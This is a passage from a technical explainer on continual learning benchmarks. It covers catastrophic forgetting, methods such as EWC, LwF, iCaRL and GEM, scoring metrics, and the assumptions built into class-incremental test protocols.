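# Continual learning benchmarks: class-incremental tests and the problem of arbitrary data streams

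## What is continual learning, and how is it scored?

Continual learning is the branch of machine learning that studies models that keep learning as the distribution of their data changes. Researchers also call it lifelong or incremental learning, mostly without a strict distinction (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning*, 2023). The data arrive as a stream, or ordered sequence, and the model must learn from new data without losing what it learned earlier. For example, an image classifier that recognizes cats and dogs may have to add cows and horses and then tell all four apart.

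Much of the interest in continual learning comes from the cost of retraining. Neural networks need long training on large datasets, and a quick update on new data alone damages what the network could already do. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) reports that industry practitioners therefore tend to periodically retrain the whole network from scratch on old and new data together. A network that could learn from new data without this damage would avoid much of that cost.

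### Why the order of the data matters

Ordinary supervised training starts from a fixed set of $n$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with its correct answer $y_i$. It assumes that every example is an independent draw from one unchanging probability distribution, an assumption usually abbreviated to "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed). Under that assumption, as Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, explain, it makes sense to look for the model $f$ with the smallest average error on the training set:

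$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, a penalty for wrong predictions. Gradient descent lowers this average step by step. Each step takes a small batch of examples, computes which change to the network's weights would reduce the loss on that batch, and moves the weights slightly in that direction. If the batch is a random sample of the whole dataset, then on average the change also reduces the loss on the whole dataset, and the steps add up to progress on all the data at once. To make the batches random, researchers shuffle the data, and they then pass over it many times, as *A continual learning survey* (De Lange, Aljundi and colleagues, 2019) describes.

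The argument fails without the shuffle. Suppose the network trains on all the cats and dogs first, then on all the cows and horses. During the second stage, the loss only measures errors on cows and horses, so nothing stops the updates from changing the weights the network needs to recognize cats and dogs. The result is catastrophic forgetting, a sharp drop in performance on earlier data after training on new data.

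In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues speculated that the many small weight changes from learning new material would mostly cancel out in their effect on older material. According to van de Ven and colleagues, McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 were the first to show that simple networks instead forgot drastically after even a little training on new items. McCloskey and Cohen called this forgetting "catastrophic" because people forget far less. The same network can learn both sets of items when training interleaves them, so a lack of capacity does not explain the forgetting.

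Most experiments cut the stream into tasks, segments that the experimenter treats as one unit for training or scoring. A task boundary is the point where one task ends and the next begins. Experimenters usually compare a method's score with two reference scores. The lower one comes from training on only each task's new data, with no protection against forgetting (papers call this "fine-tuning" or "none"). The upper one comes from joint training, which uses all the data together. Split CIFAR-100, a common test, divides a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes into groups of classes. *Natural Gradient Descent for Online Continual Learning* (2026) reports 3.7% accuracy on this test for fine-tuning and 49.7% for offline training on the full data. Its best result with stored examples, before adding further techniques, is 25.9%, roughly halfway between the two.

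Papers usually call joint training the upper bound, but no theorem guarantees that it is one. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) reports a method that reached 79.1% on a version of Split CIFAR-100 where joint training reached 78.8%, a difference within the noise. The bound also depends on how much training the reference network gets. In the same paper, the joint network saw the equivalent of about 256 passes over the data and scored 49.8% on the hardest version. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation on Online Continual Learning* (Soutif-Cormerais, Cossu and colleagues, 2023) instead trained its reference network on a shuffled stream, under the same tight schedule as the continual methods, and that network scored 35.3%. Training time does not explain the whole gap, because the networks and their pre-training also differed. The best continual method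 in the 2023 evaluation scored 30.4%, so how good it looks depends heavily on which reference it is compared with.

### Three ways to limit forgetting

According to *Class Incremental Learning from First Principles* (Ashtekar, Zhu and Honavar, 2025), most class-incremental methods keep a single network and add a mechanism to stop it from forgetting. Three families of mechanism recur in the literature.

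The oldest of the modern penalty methods is elastic weight consolidation (EWC). When a task ends, EWC stores the current weights $\theta^*$ along with an estimate $F_i$ of how strongly the network's output probabilities react to a small change in weight $i$. While the network learns the next task, it minimizes

$$\ell_{\text{current}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta^*_i)^2$$

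so that important weights resist change and unimportant ones stay free. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the resistance. The method needs no old images.

Distillation constrains the network's behaviour rather than its individual weights. Its best-known form, learning without forgetting (LwF), keeps a copy of the old network and records its output probabilities on the new images. It then penalizes the network being trained for departing from those probabilities on the same images. This tends to work when the images of different tasks resemble one another. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that when they do not, the new images may not be suitable for preserving old behaviour.

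Replay partly restores interleaving by storing some past examples in a replay buffer and mixing them into later training, usually by adding their loss to the loss on current data. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's gradient episodic memory (GEM) instead uses the buffer to check whether each proposed weight change would raise the loss on stored examples. If it would, GEM replaces it with the nearest change that would not. Other replay methods train a second model to generate imitation examples instead of storing real ones.

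### One dataset, three problems

How well these mechanisms work depends heavily on what the network must predict at test time. In a 2022 comparison, Van de Ven and colleagues separated three cases and illustrated them with Split MNIST, a toy problem made from 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. The experimenter divides the ten digits into five pairs, say 0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9, and trains the network on one pair at a time. The experimenter then shows it a handwritten 3.

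In task-incremental learning, the network also receives a task label showing that the image belongs to the second pair, so it only has to choose between 2 and 3. Formally, it learns a mapping $\mathcal{X}\times\mathcal{C}\to\mathcal{Y}$ from an input and a task label to an answer within that task.

In domain-incremental learning, the possible labels stay the same while the inputs change. With these pairs, the network must classify the digit as even or odd without being told which pair the image came from. The mapping is $\mathcal{X}\to\mathcal{Y}$. The supplement to *Three types of incremental learning* gives a more natural example, in which a network learns from cats and chickens, then from dogs and ducks, and must classify each animal as a mammal or a bird throughout.

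Class-incremental learning asks which of the ten digits it is, again with no hint about the pair. The mapping is $\mathcal{X}\to\mathcal{C}\times\mathcal{Y}$, so the network must in effect work out both the task and the answer within it. Final accuracies on Split MNIST, in per cent, were:

| Scenario | New data only | EWC | LwF | Replay, 100 images per class | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
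| Task-incremental | 84.3 | 99.1 | 99.6 | 99.0 | 99.7 |
| Domain-incremental | 60.1 | 63.0 | 71.2 | 93.8 | 98.6 |
| Class-incremental | 19.9 | 20.6 | 21.9 | 88.8 | 98.2 |

The 19.9% in the bottom row is close to what a network would score if it recognized the last two digits perfectly and never answered with any of the other eight. EWC and LwF barely improve on it, although both exceed 99% in the top row. Van de Ven and colleagues suggest that this is because a penalty can help the network learn to tell 2 from 3 while preserving its ability to tell 0 from 1, but the network is never trained to tell 1 from 2. Replay makes that training possible by putting both digits in the same batch. The problem grows with the number of tasks. Ashtekar and colleagues calculate that if Split CIFAR-100 has ten tasks of ten classes, 90 of the 99 possible wrong answers lie outside the image's own task.

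Task labels can make a test very easy. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) observe in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* that the label would reveal the answer if each task had only one class. Even with two classes per task, one can avoid forgetting entirely by training a separate small network for each pair. That approach scored 99.6% on Split MNIST, slightly above both EWC and replay, so the 84.3% scored by a network with no protection against forgetting is a low bar for the task-incremental version. Such concerns helped turn the field towards class-incremental tests.

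### The accuracy matrix

The usual bookkeeping comes from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato. After the network finishes each task, the experimenter tests it on held-out examples from every task and writes the results in a table $R$. The entry $R_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on task $j$ after training up to and including task $i$. Take a learner with these results, in per cent:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
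| After task 1 | 95 | – | – |
| After task 2 | 60 | 94 | – |
| After task 3 | 40 | 55 | 93 |

Average accuracy is the mean of the last row. For $T$ tasks,

$$\text{ACC}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}R_{T,j}$$

which here gives $(40+55+93)/3=62.7$. Some papers also average this quantity over all the rows and call it average incremental accuracy. The row means are 95, 77 and 62.7, so that figure is 78.2, a good deal more flattering than the final one.

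Forgetting, in the definition by Chaudhry and colleagues, is the drop from the best accuracy the network ever had on a task to its accuracy now, averaged over all tasks except the last:

$$F=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(\max_{l<T}R_{l,j}-R_{T,j}\right)$$

The learner above lost $95-40=55$ points on task 1 and $94-55=39$ on task 2, for a mean of 47.

Backward transfer measures the change since the moment the network finished learning the task:

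$$\text{BWT}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,j}-R_{j,j}\right)$$

It comes to −47 here, the same size as forgetting but with the opposite sign, because each task's best score came right after the model trained on it. The two measures can differ in size, as in an example from Chaudhry and colleagues where accuracy on the first task runs 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 as the model learns three more tasks. Forgetting is 0.3, measured from the peak of 0.8, while the other formula gives a loss of only 0.2 because it measures from the initial 0.7 and ignores the temporary gain.

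Forward transfer concerns the cells above the diagonal, which the example leaves blank. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato compare accuracy on a task just before the network trains on it with the accuracy $b_j$ of an untrained network:

$$\text{FWT}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=2}^{T}\left(R_{j-1,j}-b_j\right)$$

If the learner had scored 14% on task 2 before seeing it, and a network with random weights scored 10%, task 2 would contribute 4 points. This measure of forward transfer has little use in class-incremental tests, since a network can hardly name a class whose label it has never seen. Wang and colleagues define forward transfer differently, as accuracy on a task right after learning it, minus the accuracy of a fresh network trained on that task alone. Forward transfer figures from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same formula.

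### A low forgetting score can mean little learning

A learner cannot forget what it never learned. Compare the learner above with two invented ones that resist change after task 1:

| Learner | After task 1 | After task 2 | After task 3 | Average accuracy | Mean forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95 | 60, 94 | 40, 55, 93 | 62.7 | 47 |
| Nearly frozen | 95 | 94, 12 | 93, 11, 10 | 38.0 | 1.5 |
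| Half frozen | 95 | 94, 48 | 93, 48, 47 | 62.7 | 1 |

The nearly frozen learner has an excellent forgetting score but is almost useless on two of the three tasks. The half-frozen learner matches the original's average accuracy, though the two fail in opposite ways. Protecting old knowledge tends to impede new learning, and new learning tends to erode old knowledge, a tension researchers call the stability–plasticity dilemma. Chaudhry and colleagues proposed a companion measure, intransigence, for the inability to learn new tasks. Intransigence on task $k$ is the accuracy of a jointly trained reference network on that task minus $R_{k,k}$. If the reference scored 95% on task 2, the nearly frozen learner's intransigence there would be 83 points.

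The formulas for average accuracy and backward transfer can be combined to bring out the trade-off:

$$\text{ACC}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}R_{j,j}+\frac{T-1}{T}\,\text{BWT}$$

The first term, how well the network did on each task just after learning it, can be calculated from published averages. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato ran 20 tasks of handwritten digits, with the digits rotated by a different angle in each task. An unprotected network that made one pass over each task finished at 53% with a backward transfer of −8 points. With five passes, it finished at 43% and −40. By the identity above, its accuracy on newly learned tasks was about 61% in the first run and 81% in the second. The network forgot much less in the first run and ended with the better average, but it had also learned much less of each task. EWC with five passes finished at 61% and −11, which implies about 71% on newly learned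 tasks. It therefore forgot less than the unprotected network with five passes partly because it had learned less of each task. Low forgetting does not always require learning less, since GEM finished at 89% and −2, matching the accuracy of a network trained on shuffled data.

In class-incremental tests, a network that knows only the digits 0 and 1 chooses between two classes, but after five tasks it chooses among ten for the same images. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues point out that some of the fall in accuracy measured by the forgetting score comes from having more classes to choose from. They therefore also use a cumulative version of the score, which tracks accuracy on a fixed set of classes through later training and allows only those classes as answers.

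### Scoring while the stream runs

Every measure so far needs tasks, because tasks determine when to test and what to average. Online accuracy needs none. Each new example serves first as a test and then as training material: the learner predicts the answer, the experimenter records whether it was right, and only then does the learner train on the example. After $t$ examples,

$$A_t=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mathbf{1}\left[f_{s-1}(x_s)=y_s\right]$$

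where $f_{s-1}$ is the model before it trains on example $s$, and the bracketed term counts 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise. In practice experimenters do this in small batches. *Online Continual Learning with Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) makes the case for testing on a single continuous stream: when tasks arrive in blocks, a learner can take as many passes over each block as it likes, and the test does not reveal whether it learns efficiently.

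Online accuracy measures how well a model adapts to whatever comes next. It reflects old knowledge only when old material returns, so researchers often pair it with a test on past data. Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, also call the result of that second test backward transfer, although it is an accuracy rather than a change in accuracy. Their experiments show that the two scores can differ widely. On a stream of landmark photographs, a classifier that ignored the images reached 50% online accuracy by repeating the previous label. A network they built to overfit the most recent photographs reached about 80% online accuracy but only 5% accuracy on past data.

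## How did class-incremental tests with a small memory become the standard?

Early research on forgetting in deep networks used permuted MNIST, which is easier than the class-incremental test and keeps the same classes throughout. For each new task, an experimenter draws a random rearrangement of the pixels and applies it to every image in the digit dataset. The correct answers are still the ten digits. The rearranged images look like noise to a person, but a network that connects every pixel to every unit of its first layer has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, so each task is as hard for it as the original.

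Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues (2013) used two such permutations as one of three pairs of tasks in *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks*, a study of how the relation between an old and a new task affects forgetting. The permutations represented the same problem in two formats, as when a Spanish speaker learns Italian. The second pair used Amazon reviews of two kinds of product, and the third combined reviews with digits. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, helped on all three pairs. The permuted pair did not work quite as intended. A network could have connected the new pixels to pen-stroke detectors it already had, but the first layer of the best network did not noticeably change, so the researchers concluded that the later layers had adapted instead.

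Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, extended the pair to a longer sequence to demonstrate EWC. Earlier methods had handled at most two permutations, while a network trained with EWC learned many with only a modest rise in errors. The paper also tested EWC on a much less orderly stream of ten Atari games, which came in random order and could return. The agent had to work out for itself which game it was playing. Human-level play on a game earned one point. Agents without EWC never reached a total of 1 out of 10, while agents with EWC learned several games. Telling the agent which game it was playing improved the result only modestly.

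Other researchers adopted the digit tasks. *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning* (Farquhar and Gal, 2018) calls permuted MNIST a mainstay of the field and lists nine papers that used it. Anyone could rebuild the tasks in a few lines of code and compare their results with published ones. For example, *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (Zenke, Poole and Ganguli, 2017) plots its method against EWC using a curve copied from the earlier paper.

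The test was also rather easy. In *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019), van de Ven and Tolias trained a network on ten permutations with no protection against forgetting, and it still averaged 78.5%. EWC reached 94.3% and joint training 97.6%. One likely reason is that the permuted images have so little in common. Zenke and colleagues found that the first-layer weights important for one permutation were unrelated to those important for another, so protecting the old weights need not interfere with learning a new permutation. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) describes permuted MNIST as an "unrealistic best case scenario". Large networks also left little room for improvement. *Improving and Understanding Variational Continual Learning* (2019) lists one with 98.4% after ten tasks, and recommends small networks and more tasks. By 2022,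 according to van de Ven and colleagues, researchers seldom used the test because they considered it too artificial, but a 2025 replication of EWC, also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, used it again.

### From whole datasets to slices of one

*Learning without Forgetting* (Li and Hoiem, 2016) used photographs. Its motivating example was a household robot that comes with a default set of objects it can recognize and must learn new ones when the original training data are no longer available. Li and Hoiem started with a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, or on a similar collection of scenes. They then trained it on a smaller dataset, such as one of bird species or indoor scenes. Each dataset had its own output layer, so the network only had to choose among that dataset's categories.

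Forgetting in this setting was fairly mild. The network's ImageNet accuracy started at 57.0%. After the network learned the birds, it was 50.9% with ordinary training, 54.7% with LwF and 55.3% with joint training, which Li and Hoiem treated as the upper bound. LwF did worse when the new images were handwritten digits, which are a poor substitute for photographs. ImageNet accuracy then ended at 49.8%, compared with 57.0% for joint training. Li and Hoiem also divided the smaller datasets into three groups of classes and added one group at a time.

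Zenke and colleagues applied the same idea to a single dataset from the start, in Split MNIST. For a harder test, they trained on all of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and then on five groups of ten classes from CIFAR-100. Their method, synaptic intelligence, resembles EWC but estimates the importance of each weight during training rather than at the end of a task. It keeps a running total of how much changes to each weight have reduced the loss, and later penalizes changes to the weights that contributed most relative to how far they moved. On Split MNIST, an unprotected network fell to chance accuracy on the first two pairs of digits, while synaptic intelligence lost very little accuracy.

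These tests still gave the network the task label. Zenke and colleagues used a separate output layer for each pair of digits to avoid "crosstalk between digits at the readout layer". A class-incremental test measures this kind of interference. *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* (Hsu, Liu and Kira, 2018) credits Farquhar and Gal with the class-incremental version of Split MNIST.

### iCaRL

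The photographic version of that test already existed by then. In *iCaRL*, Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2016) set three requirements for a class-incremental learner. It must learn from a stream in which different classes appear at different times, be able at any point to classify among all the classes so far, and keep its memory and computation bounded or growing very slowly. They added the last requirement to rule out "trivial algorithms", such as storing every image and retraining. It also excluded a nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares each new image with every stored one. They noted that an older method had the shortcoming of needing examples of all classes to keep recurring.

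iCaRL (incremental classifier and representation learning) keeps at most $K$ old images, which the paper calls exemplars. On CIFAR-100, $K$ was 2,000, or 4% of the 50,000 training images. Suppose the network has learned 50 classes and therefore holds 40 exemplars of each, and ten new classes arrive with 500 images apiece.

The method first pools the 5,000 new images with the 2,000 exemplars. It runs all of them through the current network and records the scores $q_i^y$ that the network gives image $i$ for each old class $y$. The network has one output $g_y$ per class, which is a separate yes-or-no probability for that class. Training then minimizes

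$$\sum_i\Big[\sum_{y\ \text{new}}h\big(t_i^y,\,g_y(x_i)\big)+\sum_{y\ \text{old}}h\big(q_i^y,\,g_y(x_i)\big)\Big],\qquad h(t,p)=-t\log p-(1-t)\log(1-p)$$

where $t_i^y$ is 1 if image $i$ belongs to class $y$ and 0 otherwise, and the penalty $h(t,p)$ is smallest when the output $p$ equals its target $t$. The first inner sum teaches the ten new outputs the correct labels. The second is the distillation term, which pulls the 50 old outputs towards their recorded scores. iCaRL thus combines distillation with replay, because the old images also take part in training.

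After training, the method has to make room. With 60 classes, each may keep $2{,}000/60$, or 33, exemplars. iCaRL chooses those for a new class by a procedure called herding. Let $\varphi(x)$ be the network's feature vector for image $x$, the list of numbers that the last layer before the output computes, and let $\mu$ be the average feature vector over all images of the class. The $k$-th exemplar is the image that brings the average of the chosen set closest to $\mu$:

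$$p_k=\arg\min_x\left\|\mu-\frac{1}{k}\Big[\varphi(x)+\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\varphi(p_j)\Big]\right\|$$

As a simplified example, suppose a class has five images with one feature each, with values 11, 17, 18, 24 and 30 and a mean of 20. Herding first picks 18, the value closest to the mean. It then picks 24, because 18 and 24 average 21. Although 17 is closer to the mean than 24 is, 18 and 17 average only 17.5. The result is an ordered list in which any number of images from the top approximates the class average well. To cut an old class from 40 exemplars to 33, iCaRL deletes the last seven, without needing the original data to choose them.

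iCaRL classifies a new image by averaging the feature vectors of each class's exemplars and picking the class whose average is nearest to the image's feature vector. It doesn't use the output layer for this because the layer's weights for an old class were fitted to old features, and the features change whenever the network trains. iCaRL recomputes the averages from the stored images, so they change with the features.

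Rebuffi and colleagues then switched off parts of the method on CIFAR-100. The figures are average incremental accuracies in per cent, so they include the early stages with few classes:

| Classes per group | iCaRL | Replay only | Distillation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.0 | 57.0 | 11.7 |
| 10 | 64.1 | 58.1 | 44.4 |
| 50 | 68.6 | 61.5 | 64.5 |

When the classes came two at a time, replay alone did as well as the full iCaRL method, and distillation without stored images was nearly useless. With only two groups of 50, distillation alone beat replay alone. The stored images therefore mattered most when there were many steps, and Rebuffi and colleagues named them as the main reason for their results. The effect of herding is harder to judge. Using averages over all the training images instead of just the exemplars raised accuracy only from 64.1% to 64.5% with groups of ten, but randomly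 chosen images might also have approximated those averages well.

The iCaRL paper's test procedure probably mattered as much as its method. Rebuffi and colleagues wrote that no agreed protocol existed, and proposed one. The experimenter puts the classes in a fixed random order, gives them to the learner in equal groups, and tests it after each group on all the classes seen so far. The procedure sets no compute budget, even though the definition of a class-incremental learner required bounded computation. iCaRL made 70 passes over its training data at each step.

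### Gradient episodic memory

GEM, which appeared seven months later, checks each update against its stored examples by comparing gradients. At each step it computes the gradient $g$ of the loss on the new examples, and a gradient $g_k$ of the loss on the stored examples from each earlier task $k$. Training moves the weights a small distance $\eta$ in the direction $-g$. To a first approximation, this changes the loss on task $k$ by $-\eta\,\langle g,g_k\rangle$, where the angle brackets denote the dot product. A negative dot product means that the step would make the old task worse. GEM therefore looks for the closest acceptable replacement $\tilde g$:

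$$\min_{\tilde g}\ \tfrac12\|g-\tilde g\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\langle\tilde g,g_k\rangle\ge 0\ \text{ for every earlier task } k$$

With two weights and one old task, suppose $g=(3,-5)$ and $g_k=(1,1)$. Their dot product is −2, so the step would increase the old task's loss. GEM removes the part of $g$ that conflicts with $g_k$, leaving $(4,-4)$, and a step along this direction leaves the old loss unchanged to a first approximation. With more old tasks, GEM has to solve an optimization problem. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato kept this problem small by rewriting it to have one unknown per earlier task instead of one per weight. Their CIFAR-100 network had about 1.1 million weights. Distillation is meant to keep old predictions as they were, whereas GEM lets the old loss fall if the new data help.

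Lopez-Paz and Ranzato borrowed iCaRL's idea of splitting CIFAR-100, but they used 20 groups of five classes, showed each example once, and gave the network a separate output layer for each task. Under these easier conditions, GEM's average accuracy rose from 48.7% with 200 stored images to 65.4% with 5,120, while iCaRL's rose from 43.6% to 50.8%. They reported that on permuted MNIST, GEM took 77 seconds to run, EWC 179 and an unprotected network 11. Their formal framework allowed tasks to repeat, but their CIFAR-100 test presented each group of classes only once.

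The first tests thus differed in several ways at once:

| Work | Stream | Task label needed? | Old examples kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirkpatrick and colleagues | Permuted digits | No, labels shared | None |
| Li and Hoiem | Whole image datasets | Yes | None |
| Zenke and colleagues | Groups of classes | Yes | None |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | Groups of classes | No | 2,000 on CIFAR-100 |
| Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, CIFAR-100 test | Groups of classes | Yes | 200 to 5,120 |

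Researchers altered the format further as it spread. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting with hard attention to the task* (Serrà, Surís and colleagues, 2018) followed Lopez-Paz and Ranzato but split CIFAR-100 into groups of 20 classes and mixed them with pairs of classes from CIFAR-10. Two papers could therefore both report results on "incremental CIFAR" after running different tests.

### What happened without the task label

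Van de Ven and Tolias noted that many methods had been called the state of the art, and that EWC did well in some papers and failed badly in others. To sort out this confusion, they ran eight methods on the same network, each under every scenario it could handle, though two could run under only one. Permuted MNIST shows particularly clearly how the question affects the score, because the images can stay the same. EWC scored 94.7% when it was given the permutation, 94.3% when it had to identify the digit without it, and 25.0% when it had to identify both, which makes the test class-incremental. A method that combined replay of generated images with distillation scored 97.5%, 97.4% and 96.4% on the same three versions.

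The 2022 comparison by van de Ven and colleagues extended this to photographs. They split CIFAR-100 into ten groups of ten classes and started every method from layers already trained on CIFAR-10. Final accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Method | Task label given | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|
| New data only | 61.4 | 7.7 |
| EWC | 76.3 | 8.2 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 74.8 | 8.1 |
| LwF | 78.6 | 25.6 |
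| Replay of generated images | 71.4 | 9.7 |
| A-GEM (a cheaper form of GEM) | 73.3 | 20.4 |
| Plain replay | 76.4 | 37.6 |
| iCaRL | – | 37.8 |
| Generative classifier | – | 46.8 |
| Joint training | 78.8 | 49.8 |

EWC and plain replay perform equally well when the task label is given, but without it EWC is barely better than no protection against forgetting, while replay keeps about three quarters of the accuracy of joint training. The Split MNIST results follow the same pattern.

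Results like these made the class-incremental version look like the serious test. With task labels, the methods' scores cluster near the joint score, and using a separate small network for each group of classes reaches 76.8%, slightly better than either EWC or plain replay. Without labels, the scores range from 8% to 47%, and separate networks no longer solve the problem because the system isn't told which one to use. The class-incremental version is also more natural for object recognition, since photographs are seldom labeled with the batch of classes they belong to.

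Van de Ven and Tolias concluded in 2019 that replay seemed to be required for class-incremental learning. Replaying generated images instead of stored ones looked promising at the time, with about 91% on Split MNIST, but it failed on CIFAR-100. That left storing old images, and simply mixing them into training worked much better than A-GEM's more elaborate use of the same images. Because storage works this well, a test needs to limit it, or the obvious solution is to keep everything and retrain.

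The case for replay had two weak points even then. First, the stored-image methods in the CIFAR-100 comparison could keep 100 images per class, a fifth of the training data and five times the share that iCaRL originally had, so the memory was not always very small. Second, the best result came from a generative classifier, which stores no images. It learns a separate model of each class and picks the class whose model best fits the new image. Like the other generative methods, it could use up to three times as many parameters, which makes a direct comparison difficult. Van de Ven and colleagues therefore widened the earlier conclusion to say that a learner may need either replay or a template of this kind for each class.

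### Why the format was attractive

Researchers can turn an existing labelled dataset into a continual learning problem with only a list of classes and an order, so nobody has to collect data over months or years. CIFAR-100 was small enough for Rebuffi and colleagues to repeat their experiments with ten different class orders and report the variation. Van de Ven and colleagues ran each Split MNIST experiment 20 times. Repeating experiments this often would take far more computation with datasets the size of ImageNet.

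The clean design also helps to isolate causes. Van de Ven and colleagues kept the images, network and training schedule nearly the same and changed what the network had to predict, so they could attribute the collapse of EWC to the scenario. They could not have done this with a stream in which classes, lighting and labelling rules all changed together. The test is also hard for naive training. On Split CIFAR-100, an unprotected network scores 42 points below joint training, which leaves plenty of room to tell methods apart. Van de Ven and colleagues defend the format on similar grounds, as a convenient academic setting, but concede that it poorly reflects the arbitrary changes of the real world.

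Shared code further reduced the work of running these tests. Goodfellow and colleagues, Rebuffi and colleagues, and Lopez-Paz and Ranzato all published their code. Van de Ven and Tolias released documented code for all eight methods in their comparison, covering both digit tests. A researcher could add a ninth method and compare it with the other eight without reimplementing them.

Such code probably made the format harder to change as well as more common. The comparison by Van de Ven and Tolias assumes clear task boundaries during training, and EWC uses them to determine when to measure each weight's importance. Van de Ven and Tolias warn that without boundaries their scenarios no longer apply, and that shuffled batches and repeated passes over a task become impossible. Someone who wanted to study a less regular stream would therefore have had to rewrite some of the methods as well as the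 data loading. None of these papers measures how much this influenced what researchers chose to study.

### How dominant it became

In 2022, van de Ven and colleagues reported that datasets split by class dominated the field, and suggested that domain-incremental learning might be the least studied of the three scenarios. The field's definitions also reflect this split by class. The 2023 survey by Wang and colleagues defines even "task-free" and "online" continual learning, which sound more flexible, using tasks that have no classes in common. It lists overlapping classes separately, as learning with blurred boundaries.

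The best evidence on memory limits is a count by Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues (2023) in *Continual Learning*. They searched four major conferences (ECCV and NeurIPS 2022, CVPR and ICML 2023) for papers with "continual", "incremental", "lifelong", "forgetting" or "catastrophic" in the title, and had 77 after removing false matches. All but three limited the number of stored examples. Of those three, one dealt with reinforcement learning, where keeping all the data is not unusual, one with document retrieval, and one with standard methods under a compute budget.

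Most of the 77 papers used methods that stored no raw examples, a stricter condition than iCaRL's and perhaps a surprising one after replay had done so well. Privacy is one motive. Rebuffi and colleagues had already named learners that aren't allowed to keep raw images as a next step, and van de Ven and Tolias also mentioned privacy as an obstacle to replay. Methods that store no examples can still need extra memory, since many keep copies of old networks or statistics about each class. Verwimp and colleagues discuss this memory use separately from the main count.

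Computation received much less attention than memory. More than half of the papers did not mention how much computation their methods used, and those that compared it often did so in an appendix. Verwimp and colleagues name only five papers that made computation a central concern. Three capped it and two tried to minimize it. The sample covers only one year and only papers with certain words in their titles, and Verwimp and colleagues do not record how many used class-incremental tests. Within those limits, the imbalance between memory and computation is too large to be due to sampling chance.

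## What does the class-incremental protocol assume about the world?

A class-incremental test is one kind of stream among many. To state what sets it apart, suppose that at each step $t$ the learner receives an input $x_t$ and its correct answer $y_t$ from a probability distribution $P_t(x,y)$. In ordinary training this distribution is the same at every step, while in continual learning it changes. There are two useful ways to split it:

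$$P_t(x,y)=P_t(y)\,P_t(x\mid y)=P_t(x)\,P_t(y\mid x)$$

In the first form, $P_t(y)$ is how common each class is at step $t$, and $P_t(x\mid y)$ is what its members look like. In the second, $P_t(x)$ describes which inputs turn up, and $P_t(y\mid x)$ which answer is correct for each of them. The protocol restricts nearly all of these. Let $C_k$ be the set of classes in task $k$, with $n$ classes in every task:

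| Restriction | In symbols |
|---|---|
| The data do not change within a task | $P_t=P^{(k)}$ for every step $t$ in task $k$ |
| The change between tasks is abrupt | The first step after task $k$ uses $P^{(k+1)}$ alone |
| Label sets are disjoint, so each class appears in one task only | $C_i\cap C_j=\emptyset$ for $i\neq j$ |
| Classes are equally common | $P^{(k)}(y)=1/n$ for each class in $C_k$ |
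| Each input has one correct label, which never changes | $y=g(x)$ with the same $g$ throughout |
| The test covers all classes so far equally | $Q_k(y)=1/(kn)$ after task $k$ |

Here $Q_k$ is the distribution of the test images. Cossu, Graffieti and colleagues (2021), in *Is Class-Incremental Enough for Continual Learning?*, call the rule of disjoint labels the "no repetition" constraint. Lesort, Caccia and Rish (2021), in *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis*, call the same idea a non-backtracking chain. They think it rarely holds in practice and warn that methods should not exploit it.

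The test in the last row has a very different mix of classes from the training data at any point in the stream. On Split CIFAR-100 with ten tasks, a class makes up 10% of the training images during its own task, none in any other task, and 1% of the final test. So 90% of the final test images belong to classes that disappeared from the stream before the last task began. Cossu and colleagues object that there may be no point in still predicting something correctly if it never occurs again. That depends on who uses the model. Lesort and colleagues give the example of a researcher who discovers a new species of frog and wants to add it to a classifier without having the original photographs. The classifier must still recognize the old species, even though it will get no more training images of them.

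### Lifting the restrictions

The mildest change is to let tasks differ in size. *Realistic Continual Learning Approach using Pre-trained Models* (Nasri, Gutiérrez-Álvarez et al., 2024) gives an example in which ten classes are split unevenly across five tasks, with three classes in one task, two in another and one in another. Classes still never return, but a learner can no longer be designed for a fixed number of new classes per task.

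If classes can return, the tasks' label sets overlap. Cossu and colleagues (2021) describe how to build such a stream from any labelled dataset. The experimenter chooses the classes for each task and divides each class's images evenly among the tasks in which it appears, so a class with 100 images and four appearances contributes 25 different images each time. Such a stream can be much longer than a class-incremental one, which cannot have more than 100 tasks on CIFAR-100. Recurrence also gives the learner information, because a class that returns often is probably worth remembering. Nasri and colleagues choose each task's classes at random, so some recur often and the balance between classes varies.

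Boundaries blur when two tasks overlap in time. Let $\alpha_t$ be the share of the data that comes from the new task:

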